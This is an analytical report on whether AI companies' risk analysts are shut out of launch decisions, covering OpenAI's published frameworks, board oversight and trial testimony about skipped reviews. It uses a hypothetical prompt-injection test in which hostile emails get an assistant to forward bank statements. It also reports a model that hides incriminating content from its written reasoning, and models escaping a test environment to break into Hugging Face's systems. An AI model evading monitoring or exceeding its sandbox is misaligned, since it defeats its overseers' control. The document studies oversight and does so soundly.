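# Whether AI companies' risk analysts are shut out of launch decisions, and which escalation paths help

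## What risk analysts do, and what it means to exclude them

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software that acts on a person's behalf. These models can do harm, for example by helping someone break into a computer network or giving dangerous advice to a person in distress. The companies therefore employ people to work out what harm a model or product could do, preferably before the public gets it. Their titles vary (safety researcher, head of preparedness, responsible AI reviewer, investigator), and "risk analyst" covers all of them here. The product team builds and ships a product and answers for its use and revenue. The launch decision is whether to release a model, update or feature, delay it, or release it with conditions.

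Former employees of several companies have said that product teams bypass, rush or overrule the analysts. The company would have to fix each of these problems differently, though an analyst who never heard of a launch and one who lost the argument about it may both tell a reporter that the company ignored safety.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, often by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). Analysts test the model along the way, and staff often use it inside the company before customers do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a sequence of steps that older industries already follow: decide how much risk is acceptable, identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely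 and how severe it would be, compare the estimate with the limit, and reduce any risk that exceeds it. After adding each safeguard, the company should assess the risk again, and it should hold back the release until the risk is within the limit.

Suppose a company wants to launch an email assistant on 20 May that reads a user's mail, answers it and pays bills. Dan runs the product team and Ruth is the risk analyst. She worries most that a stranger could hide an instruction in an ordinary-looking email, such as to forward the last bank statement, and that the assistant would obey. She writes 500 such emails, and the assistant obeys 60 of them. The engineers add a filter, she runs the test again, and the number falls to 10. Her report on the remaining risk goes to a vice president, who decides whether to launch the assistant on 20 May.

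At a large developer, many people share Ruth's job. OpenAI's account of its voluntary commitments (2025) lists a preparedness team for potentially catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and platform safety teams that watch how people use a model after release. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness, whose duties included working out how a model might cause harm, testing what it can do and determining when it needs further safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group receives the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. By contrast, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the risk framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not define how the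 company reaches deployment decisions.

Launch planning has its own timetable, which runs alongside the risk tests. OpenAI's *Strategy & Operations Launch Programs*, a job notice, describes staff who turn product teams' requirements and timelines into plans for marketing, communications and events. Its *Program Manager, Safety* notice describes someone who gathers views on risk from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. In a third notice, OpenAI gave one employee the job of managing pre-launch safety reviews and sharing launch calendars with Microsoft, its partner. An analyst who cannot see the launch calendar cannot plan a three-week test, and events staff may have booked a venue by the time the analyst finishes a second round of testing.

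Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Risk findings can change how a company handles a model before its release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and then extended its monitoring of the model. It confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began the release two days later. Outsiders know much less about decisions to use a model inside the company, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, although the most advanced systems are often used there first.

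### Three forms of exclusion

Ruth did her work on time and had access to the real product. A company excludes an analyst when it makes the launch decision without her, or gives her too little time or information to assess the launch.

In the simplest form of exclusion, nobody consults the analyst. The company requires a review only for new products, and Dan's team regards the email assistant as an update to an existing app, so it sends her nothing. She learns of the launch from the press release. This can happen without bad faith. Someone has to judge which changes count as new, and that judgment determines whether she has anything to review.

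Suppose instead that Dan consults her on Friday 15 May. Five days are enough to run the first round of hostile emails, but not to build a filter and test again. She can identify the problem, but her only remedy is to delay the launch. If Dan had consulted her three weeks earlier, she would have come to the same meeting with a filter. Late consultation leaves engineers too little time to fix a problem, so the company must choose between launching with it and not launching, and the analyst looks like an obstacle.

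Missing information is harder to spot from outside. Ruth has her three weeks, but the version she tests cannot yet pay bills, and nobody tells her that Dan's team will switch payments on at launch. She approves it in good faith, and the review filed under her name looks complete, although it doesn't cover the version the company releases.

### Overruling, and why it needs a different remedy

Now suppose none of this goes wrong. Ruth tests the right version, reports that the assistant still obeys 10 hostile emails in 500, and recommends launching without payments until the engineers reduce that number. The vice president reads the report, questions her for an hour, and launches on 20 May with payments switched on and capped at $50 each. The company has overruled Ruth, which means it heard her advice and decided against it. The decision may still be a good one, because Ruth's job is to look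 for harm, and somebody has to weigh that harm against the benefits to users and the downsides of a delay. A low cap might be a sensible response to a 2% failure rate in a test that contained only attacks.

Companies can end exclusion by giving risk analysts better access. Putting Ruth on the launch calendar, giving her the final version three weeks ahead and telling her who will receive it would prevent all the failures described in the previous section. These steps would not have changed her meeting with the vice president, because she already had all of this access and information. Anyone who thinks that launch was wrong has to argue about who should decide: whether the vice president should hold that power if a bonus depends on the launch date, whether he should have to give written reasons, and whether a board committee should be able to reverse him.

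A right to object is useless to an analyst who does not know a launch is coming. Requiring her signature before any launch would be more useful, provided she signs off on the version the company ships.

Excluding risk analysts can also be a way of overruling them. A vice president who expects them to object to a launch can move the date forward, so that they object too late or never have time to form an objection. This is exclusion by definition, but it has the same effect as overruling the analysts, without the vice president having to argue with them. Rules that guarantee analysts access won't work for long if the same person also controls the schedule. When a review turns out to have been rushed, it is therefore worth asking who set the date and whether that person had reason to expect bad news.

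European data protection law already treats the two problems separately. It provides for a data protection officer, who advises an organisation on its handling of personal data. The organisation must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner", as quoted in legalguide.ie's *High Risk Holders*. The Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on privacy, gave more detail in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016). According to the summary in the Society for Computers and Law's *Article 29 Working Party Guidance on Data Protection Officers*, the working party recommended that the officer be present where managers take decisions that affect data protection, and receive all relevant information early enough to give adequate advice. These recommendations on presence, information and time address the three forms of exclusion almost one for one.

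The working party recommended that managers give the officer's opinion due weight and, if they reject it, record why. The law firm Alston & Bird noted in its reading of the guidance that the role carries no decision-making authority, so the officer still cannot block a decision.

### Reporting line, decision right, embedding, escalation path

Risk analysts, like the data protection officer, have some kinds of standing in an organisation and lack others. Four terms help to distinguish these kinds.

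A reporting line is the chain of managers who decide a person's work, pay and promotion. A decision right is formal authority to approve, block or reverse a launch, not just advise on it. Embedding means placing analysts inside the research or product teams whose work they assess. The usual alternative is a central risk function, a separate team with its own head. An escalation path is the route a concern takes from the person who has it to someone with the power to act on it. An analyst can have any one of these four without the other three, though people often discuss them together.

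Suppose Ruth works in a central risk function whose head reports to the chief executive, and Dan has no say over her salary. She may still have no right to block his launch, no desk near his engineers, and nobody else to turn to if the head of risk thinks her concern is unfounded. Internal auditors report to a higher level. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes them as reporting directly to the board. Their job is to check whether a company's risk controls work, not to decide whether a launch goes ahead.

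If the company moves Ruth into Dan's team, she will hear of the payments feature on the day an engineer proposes it. This may be the best remedy for exclusion. But if Dan now also writes her performance review, she depends on the person whose launch she may have to criticise, and joining his team does not by itself give her a veto or a way to escalate concerns past him. She can sit with Dan's engineers and keep her manager in the risk function, though a company that moves analysts into product teams may well also change who they report to.

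A company can also give people the right to decide on a deployment without including them in other ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that a team of staff supervise and report on a company's own use of its models, and that a separate, independent board at a higher level take the final decision. Members of such a board could refuse a deployment without working among the builders or answering to their managers. But they would depend heavily on the report that reached them, so a company could give them full authority and still leave them in the position Ruth was in when she tested the wrong version.

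A person who is not consulted and cannot block a launch has only an escalation path. For example, an engineer in the billing department notices that the email assistant can make payments, and remembers Ruth saying that it could not. He can use an internal reporting channel, a formal and often anonymous way for staff to report a suspected breach within the company. At OpenAI, for instance, any employee may report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework.

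Rosenbacke and colleagues name four things that people need before they can decide to stop a system: information, authority, independence and time. Risk analysts who are excluded lose information or time. A decision right gives them authority, and reporting to someone outside the product team gives them some independence. An analyst who is short of all four can still escalate a concern, but this works only if the person who receives it has all four.

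### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders almost never see a launch meeting. They rely on published company documents, sworn testimony, lawsuits, press reports that quote unnamed staff, and statements by people who resigned or lost their jobs.

Company documents are the easiest evidence to find, but readers can easily infer too much from them. A framework or a job notice describes how a company intends to handle a launch, but doesn't prove that Dan's team handled it that way. The reports that developers publish alongside a new model, usually called system cards, are better evidence of what happened because they contain actual results, some of them unwelcome. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. But readers learn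 little from these findings about who argued for or against the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company documents its justification for accepting the remaining risks, but a published summary need not include the evidence that decided the launch. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) makes the general point that the evidence most important to a decision can stay inside the company.

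Sworn testimony is more reliable than most personal accounts because a witness who lies risks prosecution. But witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, sometimes years after the event, and may know of a skipped review only because a colleague mentioned it.

Unnamed staff will tell a reporter things they would never say under their own names, but readers can't tell how close those staff were to the decision or what they hoped the story would achieve. Even basic facts can be disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that when the Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the company replied that the team remained. Staff who are moved in a reorganisation may believe their team has been abolished, while the people who ordered the move consider it a transfer.

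People who leave can speak under their own names, often from direct knowledge. Some mainly want to argue for a policy. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His view does not show that anyone kept him out of a particular decision. Others speak for colleagues who have said nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected other departing safety staff shared his belief that the company was not ready for what it was building, but he could not speak to the reasons for all the resignations.

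Dismissed staff also have their own conduct to defend, so neither they nor their former employer is a neutral witness. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026, they wrote a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they give a detailed account of events and acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

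Lawsuits can force companies to make internal documents public, which nothing else on the list does reliably. But a complaint gives one side's strongest version of events, and many suits settle before a court tests it. Lawyers also pick the documents that are useful to them, so an analyst's worried email may appear without the reply that answered it.

All these sources are also subject to selection bias. Suppose that Ruth and her colleagues object to 20 launches in a year. The company delays or changes 15 of them and goes ahead with the other 5. Reporters hear of 3 of those 5 and none of the 15, because a company fixing a problem before launch is not much of a story. The public sees three objections, all overruled, when the company actually overruled one in four. A second company, whose analysts objected only 5 times and lost every time, could leave the same public record.

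Sometimes a company itself reports that it acted on a concern. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing. Companies choose which of these episodes to publicise, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement who had asked for the pause or whether anyone had resisted it.

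Selection also hides some cases of exclusion. An analyst who never learns of a launch cannot complain about it, and if no harm follows, nobody investigates. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal left former coworkers afraid to speak. If so, there will be fewer accounts from the people best placed to give them. Published cases can therefore establish that exclusion happens and how it happens, but they are a poor guide to how often.

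Attendance lists would help a great deal, but companies almost never publish them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to keep a record of each consequential decision. It would name the people who provided the evidence, anyone who challenged the plan in advance, and the person who made the choice. It would also include the challengers' arguments, whether the company could still halt or reverse course, and how things turned out. Only a supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The public would get a summary that named the person responsible for the decision and said whether anyone had challenged it.

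## Who may stop a launch under the companies' published rules

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, names an adviser, a decision-maker and a body that can reverse the decision. It was still the latest version in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the company's restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in progress.

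### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

The framework applies to few launches. OpenAI wrote it to address "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the earlier reports no longer fit. If it is unclear whether a launch is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides. In the email example, Dan's team made that judgment itself, and Ruth did not hear about it.

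Ruth's assistant would probably fall outside the framework, because a stranger who tricks it into forwarding bank statements does real harm, but nowhere near this scale. Suppose instead that she runs automated tests of a new model's hacking ability. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or an outside evaluation.

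A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI wants these further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

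The recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision on the launch and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If OpenAI keeps this promise, Ruth can find out whether leadership followed the group's advice, even if nobody invited her to the meeting.

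### Advisers who cannot "filibuster"

Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" (block a decision by dragging out the debate). OpenAI doesn't explain this rule in the framework, but there are plausible reasons for it. The group may ask for more tests and has no general deadline, so if leadership had to wait for a recommendation, the group could block a launch for good without ever finding the model unsafe or having to defend a refusal. Some decisions are also urgent. If a released model turns out to be helping attackers, the company should be able to switch on a new filter before a committee meets.

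However, the rule goes much further than these reasons require. It lets leadership approve a launch after three months of requests for more tests, but also before the group has opened the report, which would plainly exclude the group. OpenAI already has a fast track for the group to handle urgent risks. It could prevent endless delay by giving the group a deadline, say three weeks, after which leadership could go ahead without it. It could also require leadership to record why it acted alone and to tell the board committee at once. The decision rules contain neither requirement, whereas European privacy guidance recommends that managers who reject a data protection officer's advice record their reasons.

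Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. OpenAI says this arrangement aims to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and most executives choose their own advisers. But a member who wants another term has a reason to be less critical of a launch that the chief executive badly wants. Rosenbacke and colleagues think people need information, authority, independence and time before they can stop a system. The two reports give the group information, but its authority, independence and, ultimately, time depend on the person it advises.

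### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, to the list of risks.

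In this document, OpenAI assigns responsibility mostly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For the launch decision, OpenAI refers readers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework, including the one on filibustering.

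The Safety Advisory Group has a smaller role under the newer framework. Under the older one, it has to assess whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the newer one, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk, informed by recommendations from the group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the newer rules. A regulator could probably act if OpenAI deployed a model without a written justification, but would have a harder case if OpenAI had written one and its leadership had ignored the group.

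### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, its chief executive, as a member. He had left the committee by September, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

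The committee gained firmer powers a year later. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object, and each obtained terms. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

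- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
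- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

These powers are stronger than those the committee has under the Preparedness Framework, where it reviews decisions and the board can reverse them.

On paper, then, OpenAI has a committee that can block a launch and has a legal duty to disregard financial interests. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen nonetheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee had caused delays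 on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is sworn testimony from someone with direct knowledge, and it is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has delayed one of its launches. It leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, and Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works. By Kolter's account, the committee delayed launches informally by asking questions, which the Safety Advisory Group cannot do if leadership chooses not to wait.

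The committee's main weakness may be its lack of independent information. Its four members are part-time directors, company leadership briefs them on the safety tests, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The committee's remit also ranges from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter reported by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The members can't check all of that themselves, so they depend on what managers and analysts choose to send them.

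The nonprofit's and the corporation's boards also overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the corporation's board. About two months before the deadline, Not For Private Gain counted one such director, Kolter. The others sat on both boards, so almost every director who reviewed the corporation's decisions for the nonprofit also had a duty to the corporation.

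The power to stop a launch may also come too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity with the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI made these decisions about testing within days, when no launch was imminent. The committee's authority extends to model development, but it could have intervened only if someone had told it what was happening, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone did. The company later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

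### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's framework required the company to stop developing such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The company expected to have updated the framework by the time a model reached that level.

It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised these safeguards when it needed them, although the framework was meant to set such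 standards in advance. OpenAI wrote the new controls when it had a finished model to release, which is when the pressure to find them sufficient is greatest, though it could answer that they were the standards the rule called for.

OpenAI published three long posts about Astra, on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. They cover isolation, monitoring and test scores at length, and they show that the company accepted expensive delays. They do not show what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the final decision, or whether the board committee reviewed it. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that frontier training runs should require structured safety documentation before they continue, and that it was working on a framework for this.

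### Decision rights at five other companies

The table compares OpenAI's rules with those in the 2025 safety frameworks of five other developers. Companies revise these documents often. For instance, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement the following April.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
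|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability report, plus internal and sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision before launch |
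| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | The "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named; the board has general oversight |
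| xAI | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because an officer with a risk title shares the decision. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects some of Anthropic's directors.) The protection this gives depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Nobody at the company could easily exclude him from a launch decision, and he would understand the test results better than most directors. But he had a large part in building the models whose risks he was judging.

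Outsiders can't tell from Google DeepMind's and Meta's published rules who makes the launch decision. A "leadership team" might include the head of risk, or it might consist of the people whose product is waiting to launch. The xAI row is based on the Future of Life Institute's reading of xAI's framework.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in more detail. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, then scored each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are to be expected when a young industry is judged by the standards of much older ones. They therefore also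 calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The gap was widest for risk governance, which covers decision-making, challenge to management, audit and board oversight. The median was 20%, and a company that copied the best of its peers would reach 75%. This is somewhat encouraging because, although nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of an AI model, banks and airlines have long had risk officers, and AI companies can follow their example.

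Few of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had written down that they had a central risk function with a senior head. On the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, a rough test of this, the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

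These scores rate what companies write, and the researchers warn that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they note that scoring involves judgment. Only four companies got any credit for a risk officer. OpenAI was not one of them, though it was advertising for a head of preparedness in the month the study appeared. A company could also score well by describing a chief risk officer in full, yet never tell that officer when launches are planned. The wording of these documents does have some legal weight. In California, a company can pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause has committed to very little that it could violate.

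### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice requires more structure of its signatories than most of these frameworks provide. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. The board, or one of its committees, oversees how the company manages the risk. Senior managers are responsible for managing particular risks. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the whole process. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the process works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

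Under the commitment, the executive who monitors risk may not also be responsible for the business activities that create it, such as research or product development. A chief science officer could therefore own a risk but could not monitor it for the company. The Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto, so a signatory can comply in full and still leave the launch decision with its chief executive.

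Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment. OpenAI signed the whole Code. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the longer document the Code requires, names the board of OpenAI's Irish company as the body that oversees systemic risk. It does not name the executive who monitors that risk or the person who gives the board assurance.

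## Skipped and shortened safety reviews at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, before OpenAI had written its Preparedness Framework, its most capable models went to the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with Microsoft, its partner and a major investor. Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the process in 2021 and later agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold was due for review before its first release, or before either company built it into a further product. Staff documented which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where engineers can add filters that the bare model lacks.

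Microsoft said that the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its description leaves out who sat on the Deployment Safety Board and what happened if the members withheld approval. The reviews were fairly crude. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until November 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. The review was therefore an unreliable test, but a company that skipped it lost the only formal occasion on which somebody had to examine the model.

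In this section, "the safety board" means OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft, and "the directors" means the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

### The testimony and the verdict

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder, accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Four witnesses spoke about safety reviews or the directors' oversight: Toner; her fellow director Tasha McCauley; Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until 2024; and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024.

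On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jury had not addressed the central questions of the case. The verdict neither confirms nor refutes what the four witnesses said about safety reviews. They testified under oath, though Murati now runs a competitor of OpenAI.

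### Three features and one approval

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The piece summarizes a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders.

The summary doesn't show whether the safety board had refused the other two features or had not yet reviewed them. If it had not yet reviewed them, Altman could have been describing approvals that he expected to receive. The summary also doesn't show whether OpenAI released the features anyway. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI launched something unsafe.

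This account is better evidence about the directors' position. According to it, they heard the result of the review from the chief executive, who wanted to release the product, and Toner found the discrepancy only afterwards. A director who believes that reviewers have approved a feature has no reason to ask about it. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they could have spotted the discrepancy the same day, whether or not it was deliberate.

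### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Campbell described the incident at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In Hagey's account, Altman did not tell the directors about it.

This is the clearest case of exclusion at OpenAI in these years, because the product reached the public before the reviewers had given an opinion. It is less clear who excluded them. *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi's long commentary on Hagey's reporting, says that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. The summary of Hagey's excerpt says only that he failed to tell the directors about the launch. If Microsoft went ahead alone, better launch rules inside OpenAI would not have prevented it. OpenAI would have needed leverage over Microsoft,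 such as a contract requiring the safety board's approval to use the model.

Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about OpenAI's habits and said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". I found no response to this concern in the reported testimony.

 thezvi takes a graver view of the incident, because text from the experiment later entered the training data of other models and plausibly affected them for good, but offers no measurement of the effect. Campbell's argument is the sturdier one. Nobody can tell which unreviewed launch is the harmless one until somebody has reviewed it. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That was awkward for Musk, though it has no bearing on what happened in India.

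### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

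If Murati is right, the review took place, and this was at most an attempted exclusion. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a board should make of that. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer's job was to give an opinion on facts Molo hoped to prove. Murati's testimony contradicts the most important of those facts.

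Altman may have had a reasonable case for skipping the review, because Turbo was a revision of a model that the safety board had already seen. Even thezvi, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, calls skipping the review "not crazy" but objects to what Altman allegedly said about the lawyers. Lawyers are an odd choice to decide whether a revision needs a new review, though, because they can say whether the agreement with Microsoft required one but are much less likely to know whether the changes had made the model more dangerous.

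Murati also said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. She did not take back her claim that he had told her something false, but she also did not say that OpenAI had released a dangerous model.

The review went ahead because Murati was senior enough to ask the company's top lawyer what he had really said and to send the model to the safety board on her own authority. A junior analyst told that "legal has cleared it" would probably have believed it or hesitated to check up on the chief executive. OpenAI could have spared its analysts this problem by requiring any exemption to be written down and copied to the safety board.

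Altman's reported replies were general and did not address what Kwon told him about Turbo. When Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Toner and others, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

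### November 2023: taking a concern to the directors

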